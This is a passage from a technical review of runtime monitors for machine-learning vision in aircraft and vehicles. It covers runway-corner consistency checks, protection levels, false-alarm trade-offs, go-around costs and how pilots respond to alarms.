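Satellite navigation receivers already make this kind of check. A receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, and each satellite in view supplies one measured distance. With four satellites, some position fits the measurements exactly even if one measurement is badly wrong. If there is a fifth satellite, a bad measurement will normally leave no position that fits all five.

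The receiver computes the position that best fits its measured distances to the satellites, then compares each measured distance with the distance expected from that position. If they differ by more than ordinary noise would explain, the receiver raises an alarm. Engineers call this *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). Bruvik and colleagues list the kinds of fault it is meant to catch, such as a jump in a satellite's clock or a false signal sent to mislead the receiver.

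### Applying the check to runway corners

Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to runway corners in 2025. Each corner supplies two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the image, so four corners supply eight. The unknowns are the three coordinates of the aircraft's position and the three angles of its orientation, which leaves two surplus measurements. For each image, the software does the following:

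1. It takes the network's estimate of each corner coordinate, with the predicted error size σ.
2. It finds the camera position and angles that best fit the marks, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.
3. It calculates where the surveyed corners would appear from that position.
4. It divides the gap between each marked and calculated coordinate (the *residual*) by σ, squares the results and adds them up.
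5. It rejects the image if the total is above a threshold.

If the errors are Gaussian and every σ is right, the total follows a *chi-squared distribution*, the standard distribution for a sum of squared Gaussian errors. Its shape depends on the number of surplus measurements, called the *degrees of freedom*. Designers can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the matching threshold.

The check works best when the network is confidently wrong, which an ordinary confidence alarm misses. For example, a coordinate with a residual of 10 pixels adds 100 to the total if σ is 1 pixel, but only 1 if σ is 10 pixels. The check can therefore miss a large error when σ is also large, so designers still need an alarm on σ itself.

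Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 LARD images and validated them on 1,261. They compared two ways of reading corner positions from the network's internal features. A conventional output layer, which discards much of the spatial layout, gave mean errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels, depending on the network. Their preferred layer scores every cell of a coarse grid and averages the cell positions, weighted by score. This reduced the mean errors to between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels.

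Two features of the test probably made these errors smaller than they would be in service. The researchers split the images at random, so the validation images likely show many of the same runways as the training images. When the group tested networks on separate airports in 2026, the better network had a mean error of 4.4 pixels. In the random-split test, the researchers also used the known runway position to crop each image, so the results leave out any mistakes by the detector that would locate the runway in flight.

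To test the check, the researchers first calculated the total for every validation image. The results closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve. They then imitated a failure they had seen, in which the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. When they moved the far end by that distance in every image, the totals were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no aircraft position could make a runway of the known length and width look like that.

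An error of 184 metres is easy to catch, however. For a high-resolution camera one kilometre from a three-kilometre runway and 150 metres up, it could move the far corners by about 13 pixels in the image, many times the typical predicted error. The test doesn't show how many errors of two or three pixels the check would catch, and errors that small can still matter a good deal at long range.

### When the predicted errors are wrong

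The check depends on σ, so it works as designed only if σ is well calibrated.

 With two degrees of freedom, the chance that the total exceeds a threshold t by noise alone is

P(total > t) = exp(−t/2)

With a threshold of 13.8, the chance of a false alarm is exp(−6.9), or one in 1,000 images. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, their squares are 44% larger, and the chance rises to exp(−13.8 / (2 × 1.44)), or about one in 120. If the predicted errors are 20% too large, the total is divided by 1.44, and the chance falls to exp(−13.8 × 1.44 / 2), or about one in 21,000.

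The last column below shows the effect on fault detection, assuming a fault that shifts the residual by five times its true standard deviation.

| Predicted error sizes | False alarms | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| Too small (real errors 20% larger) | 1 in 120 | 2% |
| 20% too large | 1 in 21,000 | 26% |

The network's own predictions were in the middle row, so enlarging every σ by about 20%, as Valentin and colleagues suggest, would restore the intended false-alarm rate. Without the correction, an approach with 2,400 camera frames would produce about 20 false alarms instead of 2.4. The mismatch is hard to see on a graph of 1,261 images, where it amounts to roughly ten false alarms instead of one.

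The paper contradicts itself on the direction of these effects. Its main explanation agrees with the table that predicted errors that are too small inflate the total and cause excessive alerts, while those that are too large let more faults through. But it later recommends slight underconfidence, meaning predicted errors that are a little too large, because this keeps the check more sensitive at the expense of more false alarms. The printed algorithm also rejects an image when the probability density of its total is above the threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest when the total is zero, so the algorithm would reject the images that fit best. The worked figures here follow the main explanation.

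The recommendation would be correct for an alarm on σ alone. Klushyn and colleagues warn that underconfident estimates can cause a system that discards uncertain outputs to discard good ones. Designers who also use a consistency check can't make both alarms more cautious by enlarging σ, because a larger σ makes the alarm on σ sound more often and the consistency check sound less often.

The false alarm rate also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the residuals had the correct σ but followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a threshold of 13.8 would give about one false alarm in 74 images. Runway errors seem to be closer to Gaussian than that, so the effect on a landing system may be smaller.

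### Errors that fit a wrong position

The check can't detect errors that together look like a valid view of the runway. If the network marks all four corners five pixels too far to the left, a camera pointing slightly further right would see the corners in the same place. The fit then gives that wrong angle, with almost no residual. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as errors in different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors at all.

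Parallel runways are the most worrying case for a check based on runway geometry. If the network marks the corners of 14L when the aircraft should land on 14R, and the two runways have similar dimensions, the marks fit a position that is wrong by the distance between the runways. The geometry check cannot detect this error, though satellite navigation easily could.

Four runway corners also give only eight measurements for six unknowns, so the consistency check has few to spare. Klushyn and colleagues propose discarding points with a large predicted error before calculating a position. On photographs of people, their method removed about one point in six and made the remaining predictions more reliable. But discarding one runway corner would leave six measurements for the six unknowns. Some position would then normally fit them exactly, even if the measurements were wrong, so the check could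 not detect the error.

### A limit on the error in metres

The position can be wrong even when the measurements pass the check. The most dangerous case is *hazardous misleading information*, in which the system reports that its position is usable but the error is larger than the alert limit. Bruvik and colleagues extend the 2025 work by calculating a *protection level*, a bound on the position error that accounts for faults the check may have missed. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the aircraft may use the camera's position. Otherwise, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft uses other instruments.

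They calculate a separate protection level for each direction:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The first term covers an undetected fault. The slope g measures how far a fault moves the position for each unit of disagreement it leaves in the residual. The software calculates g for the most harmful direction of error in each corner and keeps the largest value. The number λ is the amount of disagreement at which the chance of missing a fault falls to the permitted level. The second term covers ordinary noise. The software derives σ, the predicted position error in metres, from the pixel errors, and k is a multiplier set by the acceptable risk.

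The case study allows a total risk of one in 100,000 that an undetected error exceeds the protection level. Half of this is for noise, which makes k about 4.6, and the other half is for faults. The study assumes that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, so the chance of a fault in any of the four is about one in 2,500. To stay within the risk allowance, the check may miss at most 1.25% of those faults. This limit and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 make λ about 7.

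Suppose g is 1.5 metres and σ is 2 metres for the aircraft's height. The protection level is 1.5 × 7 + 4.6 × 2, or about 20 metres. This is below an alert limit of 25 metres, so the system is available. If haze doubles the predicted pixel errors, both terms double and the protection level rises to about 40 metres, making the system unavailable. This is still a confidence alarm because it depends on the network's predicted errors, but its threshold is an error in metres that matters to the operation.

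### The runway case study

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 metres wide and three kilometres long, seen by a 12-megapixel camera, with an error of one pixel in locating the runway's corners. They calculated protection levels using two methods. The first estimates both the aircraft's position and its orientation from the image. The second estimates only the position and takes the orientation from another source, such as inertial sensors. These are the results two kilometres from the runway.

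| Direction | Position and orientation from the image | Position only |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | More than 700 m | Less than 140 m |
| Sideways | 24–52 m | About 2.5 m |
| Height | 24–52 m | About 6 m |

If the alert limit for height were ten metres, the position-only system would be available and the other would not. The distance along the runway is hardest to bound because moving forward and tilting the camera shift the corners in nearly the same way. An error in this distance also affects the descent. On a three-degree path, an error of 700 metres changes the aircraft's correct height by about 37 metres.

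The position-only figures assume the aircraft's orientation is known exactly. At two kilometres from the runway, a heading error of 0.1 degrees would shift the view of the runway as much as moving the aircraft 3.5 metres sideways. That is more than the sideways protection level, so a working system would need to include the inertial sensors' errors.

Marking more points on the runway also helps. At one kilometre, the protection level along the runway fell from more than 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20 and less than 26 metres with 30. In theory, once there are enough points, each quadrupling of their number halves the noise term and reduces the fault term by a factor of about 2.8. These gains assume that the points' errors are independent. If the same network marks 30 points along the same two edges, a shadow or a patch of snow could displace many of them together.

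### The missing fault rates

The assumed fault rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but Bruvik and colleagues point out that nobody has measured an equivalent rate for a network that marks runway corners. They use one in 10,000 as an example and leave measuring the actual rate to future work.

The probability of a faulty corner matters because, with four corners, the method can cover only one fault at a time. The remaining corners must determine the position and orientation, which takes three. If faults are independent and each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, two or more will be faulty in about six of every 100 million images, which is less than 1% of the total risk allowance. But if each corner were faulty more than about once in 775 images, double faults alone would use up the whole allowance, and the method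 could not give a valid protection level.

It is also doubtful that errors in different corners are independent. When the network in the 2025 study put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, it misplaced both far corners. If one such mistake occurred in every 10,000 images, the rate of double faults would be ten times the total allowed risk. The consistency check caught this error because it changed the runway's apparent proportions, but the protection level doesn't cover double faults in general. Covering any two faulty points requires at least five points, and the added cases make the protection level larger.

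The simulation used ideal noise and no real images, and the researchers plan to test the method on the LARD dataset. Their risk allowance of one in 100,000 is also much looser than the strictest aviation targets. If the allowance were one in ten million, double faults at the assumed rate would use about 60% of it, even if the faults were independent.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

Geometric checks need an object with a known shape. A network that detects people on a landing pad has no surveyed corners to compare, so its monitor must use other information. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, which researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested on a six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi.

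One monitor checks whether the drone is flying in the conditions the network was designed for. These include a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres a second, a camera within 10 degrees of straight down and a position inside a set of mapped areas. The monitor gets this information from satellite navigation, motion sensors and a terrain map, so a misleading image can't affect it. If any condition isn't met, a safety switch marks the network's output as untrustworthy.

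The researchers made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. They deliberately flew six of the flights outside the permitted conditions. They labelled 587 of the images, chosen at random, and measured *precision*, the share of detections that were real targets, and *recall*, the share of targets that the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
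| All conditions | 74% | 51% |
| Permitted conditions only | 96% | 87% |

The monitor clearly excluded images on which the network did badly. But the size of the improvement depends on how many flights broke the rules, and flights in an ordinary service would probably break them much less often. Even in permitted conditions, the network missed 13% of the mannequins in individual images. A hovering aircraft could take several more images before landing, but a person the network misses in one image may be just as hard to find in the next.

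A separate part of the monitor checks the images. It measures their brightness, colour saturation, contrast (as entropy) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. For one flight, the researchers blurred the camera's view with three layers of transparent tape. The first three measures hardly changed, but the share of edge pixels was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the comparison flights, so any threshold between those values would have separated them perfectly. This is a good result for such a simple calculation, but the test covered only one strength of blur over one airfield. Smooth snow or water might also have few edges and so cause false alarms.

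Torens and colleagues can also combine the four measures into a single distance from the training images that accounts for how the measures vary together. A stricter limit on that distance should leave the network with images it handles better, but it also makes the system unavailable more often. They have not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights tested how well the monitor sorts images but not how the aircraft responds.

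### Forecasting unsafe movement

Another kind of monitor, like the one Lin and colleagues tested on simulated cars, predicts whether the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested such a monitor on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The aircraft had to stay within five metres of the centreline and point within five degrees of the centreline's direction.

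The monitor is a separate neural network. Its inputs are the taxiing network's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent distance or angle from the centreline, and conditions such as the time of day and cloud cover. It doesn't need access to the taxiing network's internals, which is useful when an aircraft maker buys that network from a supplier. The monitor forecasts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, roughly the minimum time a person needs to take over.

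Designers can choose which point in that range triggers the alarm. An alarm based on the median sounds when the middle forecast breaks the limit, while one based on the 99.5th percentile sounds when a value with only a 0.5% chance of being exceeded breaks it. The following results are for the best of four forecasting networks compared using 1,996 simulated runs.

| Forecast value used | Distance: violations missed | Distance: alarms that were false | Heading: violations missed | Heading: alarms that were false |
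|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.5% | 0.7% | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 95th percentile | 0.3% | 3.3% | 18.5% | 48.5% |
| 99.5th percentile | Less than 0.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 69.2% |

The distance results are excellent, but part of the task was simple. In many runs, the taxiing network kept following an imaginary line more than five metres from the real centreline. Once the aircraft is outside the limit, it is easy to predict that it will still be outside in three seconds. The heading results may better show how well the monitor predicts sudden trouble. Heading violations were about 20 times rarer in the test data, which gave the monitor fewer examples to learn from and made false alarms a larger share of all alarms.

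The test data also came from the final part of each run, after the monitor had trained on the earlier part, so the results show how well it predicts the rest of a familiar run. A new run could be harder. On a much smaller set of simulated car drives, the same type of monitor missed 1.5% of violations at the 99.5th percentile, and about 40% of its alarms were false.

The monitor that performed best at three seconds missed more distance violations when forecasting 12 seconds ahead. Another type of forecasting network did better at 12 seconds, but with longer histories it took more than 10 milliseconds per forecast, which may be too slow for some control systems. The best three-second monitor took about two milliseconds on a powerful computer.

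Like Lin and colleagues' monitor, this one needs a reliable measurement of the aircraft's position during operation. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that satellite navigation could provide it.

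## How many false alarms does it cost to catch more errors?

When Sharifi and colleagues made their taxiing alarm more cautious, it missed fewer heading violations, but more of its alarms were false. Any alarm with an adjustable threshold has this trade-off, and the number of false alarms added for each extra error caught usually rises as the alarm becomes more cautious.

In an invented landing example, designers have recordings of 1,100 approaches. The computed position was acceptable throughout 1,000 of them and dangerously wrong at some point in the other 100. The alarm sounds if the largest corner error that the network predicted during an approach is above the threshold.

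| Threshold | Dangerous approaches caught (of 100) | Good approaches interrupted (of 1,000) | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 40 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 6 pixels | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 4 pixels | 80 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 pixels | 90 | 250 | 15 |
| 2 pixels | 98 | 600 | 44 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the top row with an alarm that never sounds. Catching the obvious errors adds few false alarms, but the last few errors look so much like good approaches that catching them means interrupting hundreds of good ones.

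Engineers plot such results as a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of good approaches interrupted, and the vertical axis shows the share of dangerous ones caught. Lowering the threshold moves the alarm along the curve from the bottom left corner, where it never sounds, to the top right, where it always does. An alarm that sounded at random would give a diagonal line, because it would sound for the same share of good and dangerous approaches. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous approach has a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. It is about 92% here and 50% for the random alarm.

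Changing the threshold can't reduce both missed errors and false alarms, because every threshold gives a point on the same curve. Rescaling the score doesn't help either, because it leaves the approaches in the same order. To get a better curve, designers need a score that better separates dangerous approaches from good ones, for example one that includes a geometric check. With such a score, the alarm might catch 90 dangerous approaches while interrupting 50 good ones instead of 250.

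Earlier warnings also produce more false alarms. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that sounding a car's collision warning sooner gives the driver more time but makes more of the alerts unnecessary, sometimes because the hazard goes away by itself.

### When dangerous errors are rare

The invented test set has one dangerous approach for every ten good ones. Designers need that many to study, but a system fit for service would make dangerous errors far less often. Suppose it makes one in every 10,000 approaches. Suppose also that an excellent alarm catches 99% of these errors and sounds on only 1% of good approaches. A million approaches would divide as follows.

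| | Dangerous error | No dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | 99 | 9,999 |
| **Alarm silent** | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of approaches with a dangerous error (the *base rate*), d is the share of those errors the alarm catches, and f is the share of good approaches on which it sounds. Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so

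f = p × d / (1 − p) = 0.0001 × 0.99 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.000099

That is one false alarm in about 10,100 good approaches, a hundredth of the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, catching the one remaining error would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because 100 real alarms out of 10,099 is still about 1 in 100.

A rate of one false alarm in 10,100 approaches, with 2,400 camera frames per approach, allows only one false alarm in 24 million frames. A system cannot achieve this without persistence rules or something similar. Showing that a system meets this rate would take about 30,000 good approaches with no false alarms.

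Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that in cars too, even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are so rare. Airline accidents are rarer still. The airline association IATA (2026) reported one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. If an alarm meant only for fatal accidents also sounded on 1% of other flights, it would produce about 56,000 false alarms for each accident.

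An alarm that is usually false can still be informative. In the example, the chance of a dangerous error is 1 in 10,000 overall, about 1 in 100 when the alarm sounds, and about 1 in 990,000 when it doesn't. Whether a 1% chance justifies a go-around depends on how bad an unnecessary go-around is compared with a missed error.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let q be the probability that the output is dangerously wrong, given its score. Let C_false be the cost of a needless alarm and C_miss the amount by which a missed alarm is worse than a correct one. If the alarm sounds, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is q × C_miss. Sounding the alarm is therefore the better choice when

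q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_false

which rearranges to

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a missed error are equally bad, the alarm should sound when the output is more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when the probability of error is above about 1 in 100. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000.

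At a ratio of 10,000, the alarm in the example is well worth having, even though 99 in 100 of its warnings are false. If each needless go-around counts as one unit of loss, the 100 dangerous errors in a million approaches add up to a million units without the alarm. With it, 9,999 false alarms and one missed error add up to about 20,000. At a ratio of 100, the same alarm brings no benefit, since the total is 10,000 units without it and about 10,100 with it.

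The rule needs a calibrated probability, and calibration is very hard to check at 1 in 10,000. Suppose outputs just below the alarm threshold are actually wrong 1 time in 5,000, twice as often as the rule allows. In 10,000 such outputs, designers would expect two errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To see a clear difference, they would need about 100,000 independent outputs with scores close to the threshold, where they would expect 20 errors instead of 10.

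Designers can set the threshold without calibrated probabilities by choosing a point on the ROC curve, but then they need to know the base rate. In the invented test set, which had ten good approaches for every dangerous one, lowering the threshold from 4 pixels to 3 added 15 false alarms per extra catch. If only 1 approach in 10,000 is dangerous, the ratio of good to dangerous approaches is about a thousand times higher, so the same change would add about 15,000 false alarms per extra catch. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that is too many, but going from 6 pixels to 4 is worthwhile because it would add only about 4,000. The best of the five thresholds is therefore 4 pixels.

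The best threshold also changes with conditions. If haze made dangerous errors ten times as common, the number of false alarms for each additional error caught would fall to about a tenth, even if the score were no better at separating good approaches from bad ones. A threshold of 2 pixels would then be worthwhile, although the alarm would interrupt 60% of good approaches. It may then be simpler not to use the camera system in haze.

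### What a needless go-around costs

The ratio of 10,000 assumes that a false alarm does little harm, which is questionable if the response is a go-around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, reach the same conclusion as the cost rule, that crews should go around only when continuing is the greater risk. They add that the industry still has to work out where the two risks balance.

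Go-arounds are rare. In data from almost 500,000 flights, Blajev and Curtis found a rate of 2.9 per 1,000 approaches, while Figuet et al. (2023) found between 1.5 and 6 per 1,000 at large European airports. A short-haul pilot may fly only one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. The risk of losing control of the aircraft is higher during a go-around than in other phases of flight. About one in ten reported go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running short of fuel.

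AeroSafety World's *Go-Around Risks* (2015) describes a Boeing 757 go-around near Oslo that began at 1,500 feet in poor visibility. The crew had to level off after climbing only 1,000 feet, and the aircraft climbed steeply, then pitched down until its nose was 40 degrees below the horizon. The pilots pulled out 400 feet above the ground. Boeing's Dave Carbaugh, who recounted the case, said that crews handle a go-around better when they decide on it early than when they are forced into it at the last second.

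A confidence alarm could well cause the more difficult kind of go-around. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 published go-around events and rated 18 as high risk. These were more likely than the moderate-risk events to have surprised the crew and to have begun below the height at which pilots must decide whether to land. The review's sample was not random, so it can't give accident rates, but US airline data are consistent with its findings. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) found that aircraft typically exceed more limits when a go-around begins anywhere other than the missed approach point, where the published procedure starts.

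An alarm on the camera system can sound at any distance in LARD's design domain, which corresponds to heights from about 950 feet down to 25 feet on a three-degree path. Pilot training covers only part of that range well. Lombaerts, Mumaw and Zaal (2024), in *Statistical Analysis of Recent Go Around Flight Data*, found that only a third of go-arounds at a few major US airlines began below 400 feet, although training concentrates on low heights and speeds.

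Needless go-arounds are the problem here because pilots fly too few of the necessary ones. Blajev and Curtis cite a 16-year study of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway, and report that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. Yet crews go around on only about 3% of unstable approaches, such as those flown too fast or too high. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found a rate of 3%, which rose to only 16% for egregiously unstable approaches.

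The example alarm, which sounds on 1% of good approaches, would more than quadruple the present go-around rate. If one in ten of the extra go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, the alarm would lead to about 1,000 such outcomes per million approaches while catching 99 dangerous errors. The one-in-ten figure may be too high, because crews are probably more likely to report a go-around that went badly. In the flight data, single-aisle jets exceeded the speed limit for extended flaps in 2.4% of go-arounds.

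Even so, the figure limits how many times worse a missed error can be than a needless go-around. If a tenth of needless go-arounds end in a potentially hazardous outcome, a missed error can be 10,000 times as bad as a needless go-around only if it is at least 1,000 times as bad as one of those outcomes. That may be true of an error that leads to a crash, but it is much harder to believe of an error that the crew would notice and correct. If the aircraft can switch to a working radio beam and continue instead of going around, a false alarm does very little harm, and designers can choose a more cautious threshold.

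### Three monitors for a runway detector

To compare monitors, researchers need measures of both benefit and cost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three. Each network output receives a safety score, which adds up how safe the system is from then until the end of the run, and a mission score, which adds up how much useful work it does. Averaged over all outputs,

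- *safety gain* = safety score with the monitor − safety score without it
- *residual hazard* = safety score with a perfect network − safety score with the monitor
- *availability cost* = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored network.

Dario and colleagues use a simple version in which every error is equally bad and has no effect on later images. Safety gain is then the share of all images that the model got wrong and the alarm rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the alarm accepted, and availability cost is the share that the model got right and the alarm rejected. Dividing safety gain by the share of images the model got wrong gives the vertical coordinate of a point on the ROC curve, and dividing availability cost by the share it got right gives the horizontal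 coordinate.

They trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. Three monitors could reject an image:

- The *conditions monitor* checks whether the aircraft's distance, its angles to the runway, and its roll, pitch and yaw are inside the design domain. In the test, these values came from the dataset's records.
- The *input monitor* uses the four image measures from the DLR drone tests and rejects the image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training images.
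- The *internals monitor* checks whether the values in the network's last layer fall inside "boxes", the ranges they occupied during correct detections in training. It is not a plain confidence threshold, though it draws on the same network.

The conditions and input monitors run before the detector, and the internals monitor runs after it. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so rejecting images at random would be right about 20% of the time.

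| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Conditions and internals | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Input and internals | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
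| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught about 215 of the 447 wrong outputs, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Rejecting the same total number of images at random would have caught about 182 wrong outputs, only about 33 fewer.

Only the internals monitor did much better than chance, raising about 1.7 false alarms for each error it caught. Adding the other two monitors caught more errors, but with about 4.3 false alarms for each additional one, compared with about 4.5 if images were picked at random from those still accepted. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside the design domain and 20% of those inside it, so the designers' boundary was a poor predictor of its errors.

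Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The test results support this only weakly. Three monitors with the same individual catch rates that rejected images at random, independently of one another, would together have caught about 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% the real monitors caught.

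The conditions monitor can still be defended because the detector was not meant to work outside its design domain. Rejecting an output there is correct under the system's rules, even if the box is accurate. Large errors might also be easier to catch than boxes that narrowly fail the 70% overlap test, but errors in service should be far rarer than one image in five. If the three monitors performed as well as they did here when only 1 output in 10,000 was wrong, about one alarm in 8,000 would be real. The researchers consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

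### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged all 2,212 images in five ways, at three levels of severity. They did not change the recorded positions, so the conditions monitor could not detect the damage, and they tested only the other two monitors. These are the results at the highest severity. In each of the last two columns, the first figure is the share of wrong outputs the monitor caught, and the second is the share of correct outputs it rejected.

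| Damage | Wrong outputs | Input monitor | Internals monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41% | 70% / 73% | 20% / 18% |
| Random pixel noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

Under severe noise, the input monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. This puts it at the top right corner of the ROC curve, which any alarm can reach by sounding all the time. Because 82% of the outputs were wrong, rejecting them all is still worthwhile even if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Under mild noise, the monitor rejected nearly all the images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. The researchers accept losing those correct outputs because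 they expect such image damage to be rare.

Under severe noise and severe out-of-focus blur, the internals monitor did worse than chance, rejecting correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. Part of the reason may be that the monitor checks the values behind each detected box. If noise prevents the detector from finding the runway, there may be no box to check.

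The experiment didn't include a plain confidence threshold as a monitor, so one might do better or worse. But because the confidence score also comes from inside the network, the result is a reason to test a confidence alarm on damaged images before relying on it.

### From single images to whole runs

Dario and colleagues evaluated each image separately, which can give misleading results, as Guerin and colleagues showed in a driving simulator. In their scene, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system has to stop the car when it detects a person in the way. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if a detected object appears too suddenly to be plausible. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels.

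Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and needlessly rejected only 6.5% of frames. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the share of time the car spent moving by 80 percentage points. The car stayed stopped after the first alarm, so one false alarm could keep it stopped for the rest of the run. The accident figure is rough because only eight runs, about 15%, would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The loss of driving time is harder to dismiss, and it is relevant to go-arounds because the first alarm likewise ends the approach.

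In another test, false alarms made the system less safe. A drone that has lost its position looks for an emergency landing site. A network labels each part of the camera image as road, building, vegetation and so on. The monitor then examines the candidate sites at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

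Guerin and colleagues tested this on 420 images, most of them artificially damaged. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how well it rejected unsafe sites, but about a third when judged by where the drone would have landed. On some images, it made the landing more dangerous by rejecting the only good site.

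## How do pilots and remote supervisors respond to these alarms?

False alarms on one approach can change what a pilot does on the next. Following Joachim Meyer, researchers distinguish two responses. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, for example by going around. *Reliance* means trusting the alarm while it is silent, for example by watching the airspeed instead of checking the camera's position against satellite navigation.

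In principle, a pilot has less reason to comply with an alarm if most of its alerts are false, and less reason to rely on its silence if it often misses errors. If it never misses an error, the pilot can rely fully on its silence, however many false alerts it gives.

### Experiments on false and missed alarms

People don't fully separate the two responses. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while also watching a gauge and pressing a key when its value left a permitted range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Its value left the range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials.

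Some students had no alarm and others had a perfect one. Two more groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other group's alarm never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Real alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Missed failures that the student caught | Response time after a real alarm |
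|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | – | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 35% | – | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 100% | – | 95% | 0.37 s |

Students whose alarm often went off falsely took about four times as long to respond to a real failure as students with a perfect alarm. They were also slower than students with no alarm, who took 0.91 seconds. They seem to have checked the gauge before acting, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. The agreement rates imply about 15 wrong answers over 80 trials with the alarm that often went off falsely, nine with the alarm that often missed failures, and four with the perfect alarm.

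The false alarms also reduced reliance. Because that alarm never missed a failure, students could have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. But they kept the target centred less well during the silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they were still looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. They offer several possible reasons, including that the alarm interrupted the false-alarm group 72 times, compared with eight for the group with many misses, and that people notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss late or never.

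A newer experiment supports the explanation about noticing. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor a simulated drone with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by a similar amount. As the theory predicts, compliance was lower with the aid that gave more false alarms, and reliance was lower with the aid that missed more. In a talk on the same experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025) reported that trust accounted statistically for some of the effect on compliance but not for the effect on reliance. People may stop relying on the aid's silence because they have learned that it can be wrong, however much they trust the system.

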